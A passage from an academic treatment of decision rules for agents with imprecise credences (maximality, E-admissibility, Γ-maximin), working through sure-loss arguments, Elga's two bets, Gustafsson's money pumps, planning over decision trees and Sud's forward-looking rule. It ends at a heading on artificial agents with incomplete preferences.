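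## Sure losses and money pumps

Maximality and E-admissibility both let an agent carry out a good plan, but they also let it wander off one. Critics of incomplete preferences look for cases in which this costs the agent something whatever happens. They bring three different charges:

- The rule requires a sure loss. Every course of action it permits leaves the agent worse off in every state than refusing all offers would have.
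- The rule permits a sure loss. Some permitted course does this, though others may not.
- The rule permits a dominated sequence. The agent may end up with less in every state than another available series of choices would have given it.

If an agent could have refused every offer, refusing them all dominates any sequence of choices that guarantees a loss. An agent can also choose a dominated sequence without losing anything, by passing up a guaranteed gain. The agent that took 0.05 in Seidenfeld's tree neither suffered a sure loss nor passed up a guaranteed gain, since it fell short only in expectation.

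### Bets the agent must accept

Schervish and colleagues answer the charge that a rule requires a sure loss. They call a bet favourable if it is the only permissible choice when the alternative is not to bet, which pays 0. They prove that under maximality, E-admissibility and Γ-maximin, no finite collection of favourable bets adds up to a sure loss:

1. A favourable bet has an expected utility above zero on every member of the credal set. If it were worth zero or less on some member, all three rules would permit the agent not to bet.
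2. Suppose that some favourable bets together lose in every state. Their sum then has a negative expected utility on any member p.
3. The expected utility of the sum is the sum of the expected utilities, so at least one of the bets has a negative expected utility on p.
4. This contradicts step 1.

In the running example, the agent must buy f at any price below 0.25, because f is worth at least 0.25 on every member of the set. The same is true of g. The agent therefore never has to pay as much as 0.5 for both acts, which together are certain to pay 1.

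The theorem does not cover bets that the agent may accept or refuse. Suppose someone offers to sell the agent f for 0.6 and then g for 0.6. Both rules permit the agent to buy f, since the probability of state 1 could be 0.6 or more, and to buy g, since that probability could be 0.4 or less. An agent that buys both pays 1.2 and receives 1 in every state, so it is certain to lose 0.2.

So both rules permit a sure loss when the agent applies them step by step. They also permit the agent to refuse both offers or to buy only one.

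### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection of this kind is that the rules let an agent miss a sure gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, considers an agent that is about to be offered two bets on a proposition H, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. The agent knows both offers are coming, cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and will learn nothing about H between the offers.

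If H has probability x, bet A has expected utility 15 − 25x and bet B has expected utility 25x − 10.

| Choices | Value if x = 0.25 | Value if x = 0.5 | Value if x = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | 8.75 | 2.5 | −3.75 |
| Accept B only | −3.75 | 2.5 | 8.75 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of 5. Mahtani (2016) shows in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that an agent with one exact probability x always accepts at least one of them. The agent accepts A if x is below 3/5 and B if x is above 2/5, and every value of x meets at least one of these conditions.

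An agent with a credal set may refuse A if x is 0.6 or more for some member of the set, and may refuse B if x is 0.4 or less for some member. If x ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, maximality and E-admissibility permit the agent to refuse both bets and forgo the sure gain of 5. If x ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, both rules would require it to accept both bets. But Elga points out that for any agent without an exact probability for H, there is some other pair of bets that the rules would permit it to refuse, again forgoing a sure gain.

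Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent in this situation would accept at least one bet. He concludes that such an agent must have exact probabilities, because he finds no acceptable rule for agents that lack them. He finds maximality and E-admissibility too permissive. A stricter rule might have the agent bet according to the midpoint of its range. If its probability for H ranged from 10% to 80%, it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. But someone who thinks the evidence is too poor to fix a probability should be equally suspicious of a rule that fixes a price. Elga also rejects rules that depend on the agent's plans or past choices.

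Levi had already accepted the result, since he doesn't require an agent's choices to fit a single probability. Elga quotes his view that denying it would impose "an excessive rigidity" on judgments of probability. Elga also quotes a footnote in which Seidenfeld repeats a saying attributed to General George Marshall, that a coward is someone who will bet neither on an event nor against it at odds of 1 to 2. Seidenfeld doesn't know whether such a person is a coward, but he is sure that "cowards may be rational".

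### Whether foresight removes the problem

In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler objects that Elga values each bet as if the agent would never see the other one. An agent that knows about both should take its later choice into account when it decides about A.

Chandler shows that this does not rescue the permissive rules. His credal set has two members, one certain that H is true and the other certain that it is false. Both rules permit either choice about B, so suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to accept B or refuse it, whatever it does about A. On the member certain of H, refusing A is worth 7.5 and accepting it is worth −2.5, so the agent may refuse A. When B arrives, the agent may refuse that too, because the other member expects it to lose 10. (Chandler's own calculation uses the member certain that H is false for the first step, where accepting A is better.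 The proof goes through with the other member.)

Chandler argues that a ban on dominated options does not stop the agent from refusing both bets, even though accepting both is better in every state, because the agent never faces a single choice between the two courses. It decides first whether to accept A and then whether to accept B, and neither accepting nor refusing is dominated at either point.

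Γ-maximin does better here. Let x range from 0.25 to 0.75 again. If the agent has accepted A, it will accept B, because a certain 5 is better than a lowest expected value of −3.75. If it has refused A, it will refuse B, because B's lowest expected value is −3.75 and refusing gives 0. Accepting A therefore leads to 5 and refusing it leads to 0, so the agent accepts both bets. Elga (2012) concedes the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*.

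Γ-maximin avoids the problem because it determines in advance what the agent will do about B. The permissive rules don't, so, as Mahtani notes, agents who follow them can't use foresight in the same way. She also doubts that foresight is enough for Γ-maximin, arguing that an agent with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably and so can't predict its later choices.

The agent that refuses both bets has lost nothing, and nobody has taken advantage of it. The person offering the bets has saved the 5 they would have paid if the agent had accepted both. Gustafsson (2022) holds in *Money-Pump Arguments* that forgoing a sure benefit is not by itself a sign of irrationality. For example, someone choosing from infinitely many sums of money, each smaller than another on offer, will forgo a sure benefit whatever she chooses. Elga's agent doesn't have this excuse, because refusing both bets was the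 only one of its four options that was dominated. The case therefore counts against both rules when an agent applies them step by step, though less than a sure loss would.

### Swapping back to a worse version

A money pump is a series of trades meant to show that an agent's preferences lead it to pay for something it could have kept for free. In the simplest version for incomplete preferences, the agent starts with A, which it can't rank against B. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for a slightly worse version of A.

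In the running example, the agent starts with f. It may swap f for g, since g is at least as good when p is 0.5 or less. It may then swap g for f less 0.01, since that is at least as good when p is 0.505 or more. The agent has then paid 0.01 to get back f. Both rules permit both swaps, because they agree when there are only two options.

The loss can be large. If each swap costs 0.4, the agent may trade f for g less 0.4, which is better than f at p = 0.25, and then trade that for f less 0.8, which is better than g less 0.4 at p = 0.75. Another pair of swaps would cost it a further 0.8, and neither rule specifies when to stop.

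Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. This pump is not forcing, since the agent may keep f at the start or keep g after the first swap. If the agent keeps g, the exploiter has only traded g for f, which may be no gain. Gustafsson therefore tries to turn the pump into a forcing one.

He begins by arguing that the agent must not make the first swap. In the running example, the argument goes like this:

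1. Knowingly paying for something one could have kept for nothing is irrational, so it is irrational to make both swaps.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then some single choice in it is irrational.
3. The second swap is not irrational. By then f is gone, and the agent's only options are g and f less 0.01, which it can't rank. What it could have had earlier is irrelevant.
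4. So the first swap is irrational.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So the first swap is irrational even if the agent would go on to keep g.

Under the resulting rule of precaution, an agent must take X now if the alternative is to move on to a choice between a worse version of X and some Y that it does not prefer to that worse version. The rule protects the agent from the two-step pump, but Gustafsson uses it against the agent in a series of four offers. The agent starts with f, and accepting any offer ends the series.

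| Offer | What the agent gets for f | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f less 0.01 | must accept |
| 2 | f less 0.02 | may accept or refuse |
| 3 | g | must accept |
| 4 | g less 0.01 | may accept or refuse |

The agent reasons backwards from the fourth offer. There it can't rank f against g less 0.01, so it might choose either. At the third, it can take g now or risk ending up with g less 0.01, so precaution requires it to take g. At the second, it chooses between f less 0.02 and g, which it also can't rank, so it might choose either. At the first, it can take f less 0.01 now or risk ending up with f less 0.02, so precaution requires it to pay 0.01. It could have kept f by refusing all four offers.

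### What the forcing pump assumes

Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete, which would count equally against maximality and E-admissibility. Besides the assumptions in the argument for precaution, he assumes that the agent reasons backwards and trusts that it will choose rationally at any point it can reach without an irrational choice. He also assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, however unlikely. Two further premises, about how making an option slightly worse affects unranked options, are true of f and g, since taking 0.01 off either leaves them unranked.

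The principle that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice is the most doubtful of these. Gustafsson reports a counterexample from Rabinowicz, in which the agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One puts B above A, and the other puts both A and the worse version of A above B. The first ranking supports the first swap and the second ranking supports the second, but neither supports making both. Gustafsson replies that the irrationality of the whole series would then never guide the agent, since there would never be a choice it ought to avoid at the time.

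That reply has some force against a theory that only criticises agents after they have acted. But step 5 has a consequence that is harder to accept. Suppose the agent uses the member of its credal set with p at 0.25 to settle every choice it can't otherwise decide. It swaps f for g, keeps g, and never pays anything. Precaution still forbids the swap, because a different agent with the same credal set might have swapped back. If this agent faced the four offers, it would refuse the first two and accept g at the third, again without paying. Both rules permit everything it does.

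*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rest on substantive assumptions that may be false, and that one of the crucial assumptions is probably false. The four offers show that an agent must pay if it adds Gustafsson's rule of precaution to its incomplete preferences, but not that maximality or E-admissibility alone requires it to pay.

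### The same menu twice

The two rules always agree when there are only two options, so Elga's bets and the money pumps can't separate them, but menus of three options can. The calculations below for repeated menus are new, although the last one uses a theorem that Schervish and colleagues proved.

Suppose the agent chooses from f, g and h, and then chooses from the same menu again before learning the state. The same state determines both payments, and the agent's total payoff is their sum.

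| Choices | Total in state 1 | Total in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f, then f | 2 | 0 |
| f, then g | 1 | 1 |
| h, then h | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Maximality permits h both times, even if the agent counts the first payment when making the second choice, because that payment adds the same amount to the value of every option. The agent may therefore finish with 0.8, when choosing f and then g would have given it 1 in either state. E-admissibility never permits h from this menu, so it rules out choosing h twice.

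This apparent advantage of Levi's principle does not extend to every case. If h is replaced by a constant payment of 0.6, both rules permit it, because it is best when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. They also permit f, which is best when p is 0.6 or more, and g, which is best when p is 0.4 or less. An agent that takes f and then g ends up with 1, but would have had 1.2 by taking 0.6 twice. E-admissibility therefore also permits a dominated sequence, even though each option in it is best on some member.

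Even where E-admissibility protects the agent, it offers little defence against a deliberate exploiter. Suppose the agent already owns f and g, which together are certain to pay 1. The exploiter offers to swap f for h, and then g for h. Both rules permit both swaps, since each is a choice between two options, and the agent's certain 1 becomes a certain 0.8. If the agent could also have swapped f for g in the first trade and g for f in the second, E-admissibility would have forbidden h both times. But the exploiter chooses which swaps to offer and can leave those out.

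### One probability for every choice

In each case, the agent's choices depend on different probabilities. Here p is the probability of state 1, or of H for Elga's bets.

| Series of choices | First choice is best if p is | Second choice is best if p is | Result | Better series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy f for 0.6, then g for 0.6 | 0.6 or more | 0.4 or less | −0.2 | refuse both: 0 |
| Refuse A, then refuse B | 0.6 or more | 0.4 or less | 0 | accept both: 5 |
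| Swap f for g, then g for f less 0.01 | 0.5 or less | 0.505 or more | f less 0.01 | keep f |
| f, then g, with 0.6 on the menu | 0.6 or more | 0.4 or less | 1 | 0.6 twice: 1.2 |
| h, then h, with f and g on the menu | no value | no value | 0.8 | f, then g: 1 |

No probability appears in both columns of any row. If one did, the series could not be dominated. Suppose the agent faces a fixed list of menus, and that its choices X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ are all best for the same probability function p. Let Y₁, Y₂, …, Yₙ be any other series it could have chosen. Each X is worth at least as much as the corresponding Y under p, so:

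E_p(X₁ + … + Xₙ) ≥ E_p(Y₁ + … + Yₙ)

The Y series can't pay more in every state, because its total would then have a higher expected utility under p, which contradicts the inequality. It also can't be unanimously preferred to the X series if p belongs to the credal set. Both results still hold when later menus depend on earlier choices, provided the agent looks ahead and uses p throughout, because it then follows a plan with the highest expected utility under p.

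Neither rule therefore requires a dominated sequence of choices. The agent can pick any probability function in its credal set and always take an option that is best according to that function, and both rules permit all of these choices. This result is stronger than the theorem about favourable bets because it covers menus of any size, and missed gains as well as losses.

The result also shows that the rules differ when an agent faces the same menu repeatedly. An agent that always takes the same E-admissible option is safe, because one probability supports every choice. Under maximality, an agent that always takes the same permitted option may not be safe. For example, an agent that always takes h gets 0.8 from every two rounds, while taking f once and g once would have given it 1.

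### When the menu keeps coming back

The loss from repeating h illustrates a general result. Suppose the menu and the set of states are finite and the credal set is closed and convex. Let X be an option that maximality permits and E-admissibility does not. If the menu is offered enough times while the state stays the same, some other available policy has higher expected utility than always choosing X under every probability function in the credal set.

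1. By the theorem of Walley and Schervish and colleagues, some mixture of the E-admissible options has a higher expected utility than X on every member of the set.
2. Because the set is closed, the mixture's advantage has a smallest value, d, which is above zero.
3. Suppose the menu comes up n times. The agent can replace the mixture's chances with shares of the n rounds. If the mixture picks an option with a chance of 0.2, the agent takes that option in about a fifth of the rounds.
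4. Rounding to whole numbers changes each option's share by less than 1/n. If the mixture involves m options and no payoff is larger than M in size, the rounding costs less than mM/n per round.
5. Once n is at least mM/d, this cost is below d, so the shared-out policy is better than always choosing X on every member.

The agent doesn't need a coin, because the rounds serve the same purpose. It also doesn't need options that only maximality permits, because every act in the better policy is E-admissible.

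Over two rounds, taking f once and g once pays 1 in either state, so it dominates taking h twice, which pays 0.8. Over three rounds, taking f twice and g once is worth 1 + p, which is at least 1.25, while taking h three times is worth 1.2. The first series is unanimously better but doesn't dominate the second, since it pays only 1 in state 2. Taking each of f, g and h once does dominate taking h three times, because it pays 1.4 in either state. In Troffaes's coin example, no combination of bets is unanimously better than repeating the sure payment of 2.35 over four rounds or fewer. Over five rounds, taking bet 2 once and bet 3 four times pays 12 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while the sure payment brings 11.75.

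An agent faces the same choice repeatedly on the same state whenever she can divide her stake. An investor who splits her money into ten equal parts, and chooses f, g or h for each, faces the same menu ten times. Putting everything into h gives her 4, while dividing the money equally between f and g gives her 5. The case against h then doesn't depend on whether she can bind herself to the result of a coin toss. If the state is instead drawn afresh each time, and each member of the credal set assigns state 1 the same probability in every round, then under every member, choosing h twice still has a lower expected payoff than choosing f and then g. But choosing h twice is no longer dominated, because f could fail in the first round and g in the second.

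A defender of maximality can accept all this. The result is an objection to a policy of always taking h, but not to a single choice of h by an agent that faces the menu once and can't divide its stake.

The result also fails when the credal set has gaps. The earlier agent that consults two experts has a set containing only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose it chooses twice from f, g and a sure payment of 0.6. Maximality permits the payment each time, for a total of 1.2, and no other series is unanimously better, however many rounds there are. E-admissibility forbids the payment both times. It permits f twice or g twice, which are undominated, but it also permits f and then g, which brings only 1 in every state, less than the 1.2 from the forbidden payments. Levi avoids this by requiring credal sets to be convex, which adds 0.5 to the set and makes the payment permissible. Seidenfeld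 and his co-authors do not require convexity, so their more general rule has this problem whenever an agent's credal set omits the probabilities at which a safe option would be best.

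## Choosing a whole plan in advance

An agent can avoid the losses described in the previous section by applying its rule once, at the start, to complete plans. If it then carries out the plan it picks, neither rule leads to a dominated result.

### What each rule permits among plans

Elga's two bets give the agent four plans. Suppose x, the probability of H, may be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Accepting only A is best when x is 0.4 or less, accepting both is best when x is from 0.4 to 0.6, and accepting only B is best when x is 0.6 or more. Both rules permit these three plans. Both rules forbid refusing both bets, because accepting both is worth 5 more whatever x is.

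The same reasoning works for any set of plans. If an available plan Y pays more than plan X in every state, Y has higher expected utility on every member of the credal set, so X is not maximal and therefore not E-admissible. An agent who uses either rule to choose among whole plans will not buy f and g for 0.6 each, or pay to swap f for g and back.

The rules still disagree about plans that only a mixture beats. Seidenfeld's 2004 tree with both mixtures is an example. The agent either buys a mixture for 0.40 before the toss or chooses among f for 0.35, g for 0.35 and a sure 0.05 after it. These are the main plans:

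| Plan | Value if p = 0.25 | Value if p = 0.5 | Value if p = 0.75 | Maximal? | E-admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a mixture before the toss | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | no | no |
| 0.05 after heads, 0.05 after tails | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no | no |
| f after heads, g after tails | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | yes | yes |
| f after either | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| g after either | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 | yes | yes |
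| 0.05 after heads, g after tails | 0.225 | 0.10 | −0.025 | yes | no |

Buying h yields a sure 0.05 after its price. Buying h after heads and g after tails is never the best plan. Buying g after either result is better when p is below 0.6, and buying f after heads and g after tails is better when p is above 0.4. Neither alternative is better throughout the range, so maximality permits the plan with h, even though an even mixture of the two alternatives is worth 0.05 more at every p. Maximality permits buying h after one result of the toss, but not after both.

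Something similar happens when an agent plans for many rounds of the menu of f, g and h, with the same unknown state throughout. A plan that takes h twice is dominated by one that replaces those two choices with f once and g once, but a plan that takes h once can be maximal. Over two rounds, taking h and then f is worth 0.4 + p. Taking f twice is better only when p is above 0.4, and taking f and g once each is better only when p is below 0.6. So maximality permits h in at most one round, however many there are. Such a plan falls short of an available mixture by 0.1 in total, whereas an agent that applies maximality step by step may fall short by 0.1 in every round.

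### Working backwards over sets of plans

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. If each path through a tree passes at least n choice points, with at least two options at each, there are at least 2ⁿ plans. An expected utility maximiser can avoid listing them by using backward induction, which replaces each later choice with the value of its best option. An agent with a credal set has no single value to use. Huntley and Troffaes therefore keep all the partial plans that the rule permits at each choice point. They combine these into longer plans at the previous choice point, apply the rule again, and continue back to the start.

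In one example, someone planning a walk can take a waterproof or leave it behind. With the waterproof, the walk is worth 10 in rain and 15 in dry weather. Without it, the walk is worth 5 in rain and 20 in dry weather. Before deciding, she may pay c for a newspaper with a forecast. Her best estimate is that the newspaper will predict rain with probability 0.6, that rain will follow such a forecast with probability 0.7, and that rain will follow a dry forecast with probability 0.2. But she gives this estimate a weight of only 90%, and the other 10% could go to any distribution.

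If she works backwards using maximality, she takes the waterproof if the paper predicts rain and leaves it behind otherwise, so only one of the four plans that involve buying the paper remains. She can't rank the two choices she has without the paper, so at the start she compares three plans instead of six. She should buy the paper if it costs less than 0.58, should not if it costs more than 1.58, and may do either in between. With exact probabilities there would be a single threshold, at 1.2.

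Huntley and Troffaes prove that, for maximality and E-admissibility, this procedure gives exactly the plans that the rule permits when applied to the full list. They assume that there are finitely many states, that payoffs are in utility, that the credal set is closed and convex, and that every state has positive probability under every member of that set. The tree must also contain no branch that earlier events have made impossible.

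The result follows from a theorem about choice rules in general. The two methods agree on every such tree if and only if the rule meets four conditions:

1. It satisfies alpha, Sen's condition on smaller menus.
2. It satisfies Aizerman's condition on deleting excluded options.
3. If two options pay the same whenever an event occurs, then after that event the rule permits both or neither. (The condition applies only if some plan containing one of them was permissible beforehand.)
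4. If the rule excludes an option after an event, it also excludes, beforehand, the plan of taking that option if the event occurs. Here the rival plans differ only in what they do after that event.

The fourth condition is related to Independence and is the one that usually fails. Maximality meets it because, on any member of the credal set, the difference in expected utility between two such plans is the probability of the event times the difference between the options after it. So if one option is better on every member after the event, the corresponding plan is better on every member beforehand. This requires every member to give the event positive probability. If one gave it zero, the plans would tie on that member, and the condition would fail even for an agent with a single probability function. E-admissibility permits the options that maximise expected utility on at least one member,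 so it inherits the conditions from expected utility maximisation.

Interval dominance fails the fourth condition for the same reason that it violates Independence. Suppose the agent gets f if a fair coin lands tails, and chooses between f and a sure 0.8 if it lands heads. After heads the rule excludes f, but at the start it permits both plans.

Γ-maximin fails more seriously. In Seidenfeld's decision tree, an agent using this rule pays 0.40 for a mixture when it works backwards from the end of the tree, but 0.35 when it chooses from the full list of plans.

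Interval dominance takes little computation, so it can still save work even though it fails. Huntley and Troffaes show that an agent can work backwards with it and then apply maximality or E-admissibility once to the plans that are left. The agent gets the same answer as it would from the full list. It can also work backwards with maximality and apply E-admissibility at the end.

Their larger example concerns a prospector who can drill for oil at a cost of 7, with a return of 0, 12 or 27, and can first pay 1 for a test with three possible results. The prospector never has to compare more than three of the ten plans at once. Only drilling without testing survives, so it is also the only E-admissible plan. The test could change the decision only after its worst result, and even then the prospector could expect to save at most about 0.21 by not drilling, well below the test's cost of 1.

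### Why an agent may abandon a permitted plan

The theorem describes which plans the agent may adopt but does not make the agent keep to one. Under both rules, each step of a permitted plan is permissible when the agent reaches it, so the agent can always carry out the plan without acting against a preference. However, other options may also be permissible at that step. Suppose Elga's agent plans to refuse A and accept B. When B arrives, the agent compares accepting it with getting nothing, and it may refuse because x might be 0.4 or less. If it does, it has refused both A and B, which is the one plan that both rules forbade at the start.

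Huntley and Troffaes (2009) examine this problem in *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making*. A diner may take scones, or pass them up and then choose between cake and ice cream. Suppose that at the start his rule permits taking the scones or passing them up for ice cream, but not passing them up for cake. If he passes up the scones and then applies the rule to only the two remaining desserts, it may permit cake too. Whether he may have cake then depends on whether he still considers the scones he passed up. A rule is factual if it always permits the same choices in the rest of a tree, whether or not the earlier options are considered.

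They prove that a rule applied to plans can be factual only if it comes from a complete and transitive ranking. Maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance are therefore not factual in some trees. A complete and transitive ranking is not sufficient, since Γ-maximin has one and is still not factual, whereas expected utility with exact probabilities is factual. They conclude that anyone who wants a factual rule must either stop choosing whole plans in advance or reject every rule that doesn't come from a complete ranking.

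An agent that follows through on its plans can accept a rule that isn't factual. Such a rule only permits more options later than the plan does, and the agent loses something only if it uses the extra options badly. But the agent has no reason to continue with its plan when the rule also permits something else.

### Elga's objection to binding the later choice

Elga considers three ways of providing such a reason and rejects them all. On the narrowing proposal, refusing A shrinks the credal set to the members that support refusing it, which have x at 0.6 or more, and the agent must then accept B. He objects that a rational agent doesn't change its opinions without new evidence. His objection seems decisive, since turning down a bet on H gives the agent no evidence about H.

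Under the planning proposal, an act is permissible only if it and the agent's earlier acts are part of a plan that was permissible at the start. Sami Petersen's rule for artificial agents is of this kind. Under the sequence proposal, refusing both bets is irrational as a series, even though neither refusal is irrational by itself.

Elga objects to both with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has refused A and is now offered B, and in the other she was only ever offered B. Her beliefs and the sums at stake are the same in both situations, so he thinks rationality can't require her to accept B in one but not the other. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, calls this demand Separability. Defenders of resolute choice, such as McClennen, reject it.

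An agent that knows both bets are coming can compare all four courses at once and rule out refusing both, just as someone who knows nothing about two teams might decline odds of 2 to 1 on either of them but gladly take both bets together. Choosing a plan this way does not determine what the agent does when it has refused A and faces B alone, so it does not show that the agent needs no special rule.

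Even if rational agents change their minds only on new information, this agent doesn't have to stick to its plan. Refusing B would be a change of mind if the agent had judged "refuse A, accept B" better than the other plans, but it only picked that plan from three it couldn't rank.

Bradley (2018), in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, describes a view he shares with Katie Steele, that a theory should not require a sure loss but need not forbid one. Maximality and E-admissibility both meet this standard, since an agent can always avoid a sure loss by following one member of its credal set throughout. Chandler argues that Elga gives no reason to prefer his principle to a slightly weaker one, which at least one rule for credal sets satisfies. But the most permissive rules violate the weaker principle too, so Chandler's defence of credal sets doesn't cover every rule used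 with them.

### Looking ahead but not back

Sud accepts all of Elga's demands and argues that a rule can still meet them. Separability stops Sally's past choices from affecting what she should do now. It does not stop her from taking future choices into account. On his forward-looking rule, an act is permissible if it meets two conditions:

1. It belongs to some E-admissible series of acts that starts now.
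2. It is not sequence-dominated. An act is sequence-dominated if permissible later choices could turn it into a series that is not E-admissible, while some other act available now would lead to an E-admissible series whatever permissible choices followed.

If Elga's agent refuses A, it may later refuse B as well, and refusing both is forbidden. If it accepts A, it will end with both bets or with A alone, and either outcome is E-admissible. So it must accept A, and may then accept or refuse B. When only one choice remains, the rule is the same as E-admissibility.

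Sud proves that this works for any series of two-way choices between bets on a single proposition. Each choice has a break-even probability, at which both options are worth the same. The proof uses the break-even probability of the last choice for which it lies within the agent's range. At that probability, both options in that choice are best, and each later choice has only one permissible option, which is best on every member. The rule requires the agent to make its earlier choices by that same probability. The whole series is then best at that probability, whichever permissible options the agent takes afterwards.

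In Elga's case the probability is 0.4, the break-even point for B. At 0.4 bet A is worth 5, so the agent must accept A. If B came first, the last break-even point would be 0.6, and the agent would have to accept B instead. Sud knows that the order of the offers matters and does not object to this. But an agent offered A first may not choose the plan of accepting only B, although both maximality and E-admissibility permit that plan. Elga complained that the midpoint rule forces an agent with poor evidence to act on an exact number. The agent here must also act on an exact number, which depends on the order of the offers.

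Sud also considers a variant in which Annie decides about A, and her twin, who only wants Annie to have more money, decides about B for her. The possible payments to Annie are the same as before, but the rule no longer requires her to accept A, because the later choice isn't hers. Sud replies that judgments of rationality depend on whether the same person is acting. That may be true, but the reply weakens his agreement with Elga, who supported Separability by saying that Sally's two situations have the same consequences.

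The rule is not enough when there are more options. In Sud's harder puzzle, a contestant who has no idea whether q is true picks one of three doors, then one of three more. Each entry gives the total prize if q is true, then the total if q is false.

| First door | Then Door 4 | Then Door 5 | Then Door 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

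Doors 4, 5 and 6 are all permissible at the second step, since Door 4 is best if q is certain, Door 5 if q is certainly false and Door 6 at even odds. But whether or not q is true, opening Door 1 or Door 3 and then Door 5 is worse than opening Door 2 and then Door 6, and opening Door 2 and then Door 4 is worse than opening Door 3 and then Door 6. Looking ahead can't protect the contestant, because whichever door he opens first, a permissible second choice can leave him with a dominated total.

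Choosing among the nine plans protects him if he keeps to his choice. Both rules exclude the three dominated plans. They disagree about Door 3 followed by Door 4, which is worth 3 + 9q if q also stands for the probability. Door 1 followed by Door 4 is better when q is above 2/3, and Door 1 followed by Door 6 is better when q is below 0.8. Door 3 followed by Door 4 is therefore never best, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because no single plan is better at every value of q.

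Sud mentions a simpler difficulty, which he credits to Bradley. In the running example, suppose the agent must first add 0.01 to either f or g, and then choose between the two acts. Whichever act it improves, it may then choose the other, which it could have had with 0.01 more.

Mahtani's objection about unstable betting has less force against Sud's rule than against the defence of Γ-maximin, because applying Sud's rule requires knowing only which later choices will be permissible. But for the same reason, the rule cannot help the contestant, who would be safe whichever door he chose first if he could rely on his own next choice.

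### Staying with what one has

Economists have a simpler way to keep such an agent from wandering from one option to another. In the 1980s, Truman Bewley assumed that an agent with a set of probabilities keeps its current position unless an alternative is better under every probability in the set. Michael Mandler later defended this behaviour, called status-quo maintenance, as a way for agents with incomplete preferences to avoid harming themselves.

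In the running example, an agent that holds f refuses to swap it for g, so the two-step money pump never begins. The agent accepts only swaps for something unanimously preferred, so it can't end with a worse version of what it had. An agent that owns both f and g is certain to receive 1, and the rule also stops it from giving up each in turn for h.

But status-quo maintenance makes the agent refuse both of Elga's bets, because the agent starts with no bets and neither bet alone is better than nothing on every member. Looking ahead doesn't change this. If the agent accepted A, it would then refuse B, because holding both is worse than holding A alone when x is below 0.4. It would end up with A alone, which is not better than nothing on every member. Status-quo maintenance therefore requires the agent to miss the sure gain of 5, whereas maximality and E-admissibility only permit this.

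The idea works better if the agent treats its plan as the status quo. It adopts a plan that its rule permits and departs from it only for something better on every member. It will never find such an improvement, because each step of a permitted plan is still permissible when the agent reaches it. An agent that planned to refuse A and accept B will therefore accept B, since refusing is not better at every x. This agent makes the same choices as one that follows the planning proposal, so it also violates Separability. But it doesn't treat its past refusal as a new reason to want B. It uses the plan to choose between options it can't rank, and the plan never requires a choice that its rule forbids.

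### Bets on an urn

Two other philosophers link the agent's choices more directly. Sarah Moss proposes that an agent identifies with one member of its credal set and acts on it. The agent may come to identify with another member, but only rarely and never as a strategy. Little time passes between Elga's bets, so the agent will normally judge both by the same member and accept at least one. Susanna Rinard holds that an act is determinately permissible only if every member permits it. So it is indeterminate whether the agent may refuse A, and also whether it may refuse B, but refusing both is determinately impermissible because no member permits it.

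Bradley objects that these theories and Sud's all forbid a pattern of choice that often serves as a reason for having credal sets at all. It comes from Ellsberg's urn, here with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. The agent will see two draws, with the first marble replaced before the second, and must choose a bet on each before seeing either. On the first draw it can win 1 if the marble is red or 1 if it is blue. On the second it can win 1 if the marble is not blue or 1 if it is not red. The popular choices are again the bets with known odds, red and then not red. Let b be the probability of blue:

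| Bet on the first draw | Bet on the second draw | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| red | not red | 1 |
| red | not blue | 4/3 − b |
| blue | not red | 2/3 + b |
| blue | not blue | 1 |

The best pair is red and then not blue if b is below 1/3, and blue and then not red if b is above 1/3. The popular pair is best only when b is exactly 1/3, where all four pairs tie. Bradley replies that a tie doesn't explain a real preference for known odds, since that preference should remain when the blue bet carries a small bonus. With the bonus, no value of b supports both popular choices, so an agent that acts on one probability throughout can't make both.

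E-admissibility and maximality both permit the two choices, even with the bonus, if the agent applies them one step at a time. The conflict arises when the agent coordinates the choices by applying either rule to whole plans. With a bonus of 0.01 on the blue bet, the pair "blue, then not blue" is worth 1 + 0.01b, where b is the probability of drawing blue. This is more than the popular pair's value of 1 unless the urn has no blue marbles. If the agent has ruled that out, maximality applied to plans forbids the popular pair.

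Bradley concedes that he has no decisive argument against someone who thinks a theory needn't allow these choices, and he notes that the experimental evidence on how people choose is mixed. But he points out that anyone who takes this view gives up one of the usual reasons for using credal sets. He also suggests how the three theories might avoid the problem. Elga's bets depend on a single event, whereas the urn bets depend on two separate draws, and coordinating choices may matter less for the urn bets.

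The separate draws matter less than this suggests, because both come from the same urn. Anything that lowers the value of the blue bet raises the value of the bet on "not blue" by the same amount, so an agent that takes both is as well protected against the unknown proportion as one that takes the two bets with known odds. An agent that plans both choices together therefore has good reason to take the pair with the bonus. An agent that faces only one of the choices cannot offset the unknown proportion, and both rules still allow it to prefer the known odds.

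## Artificial agents with incomplete preferences

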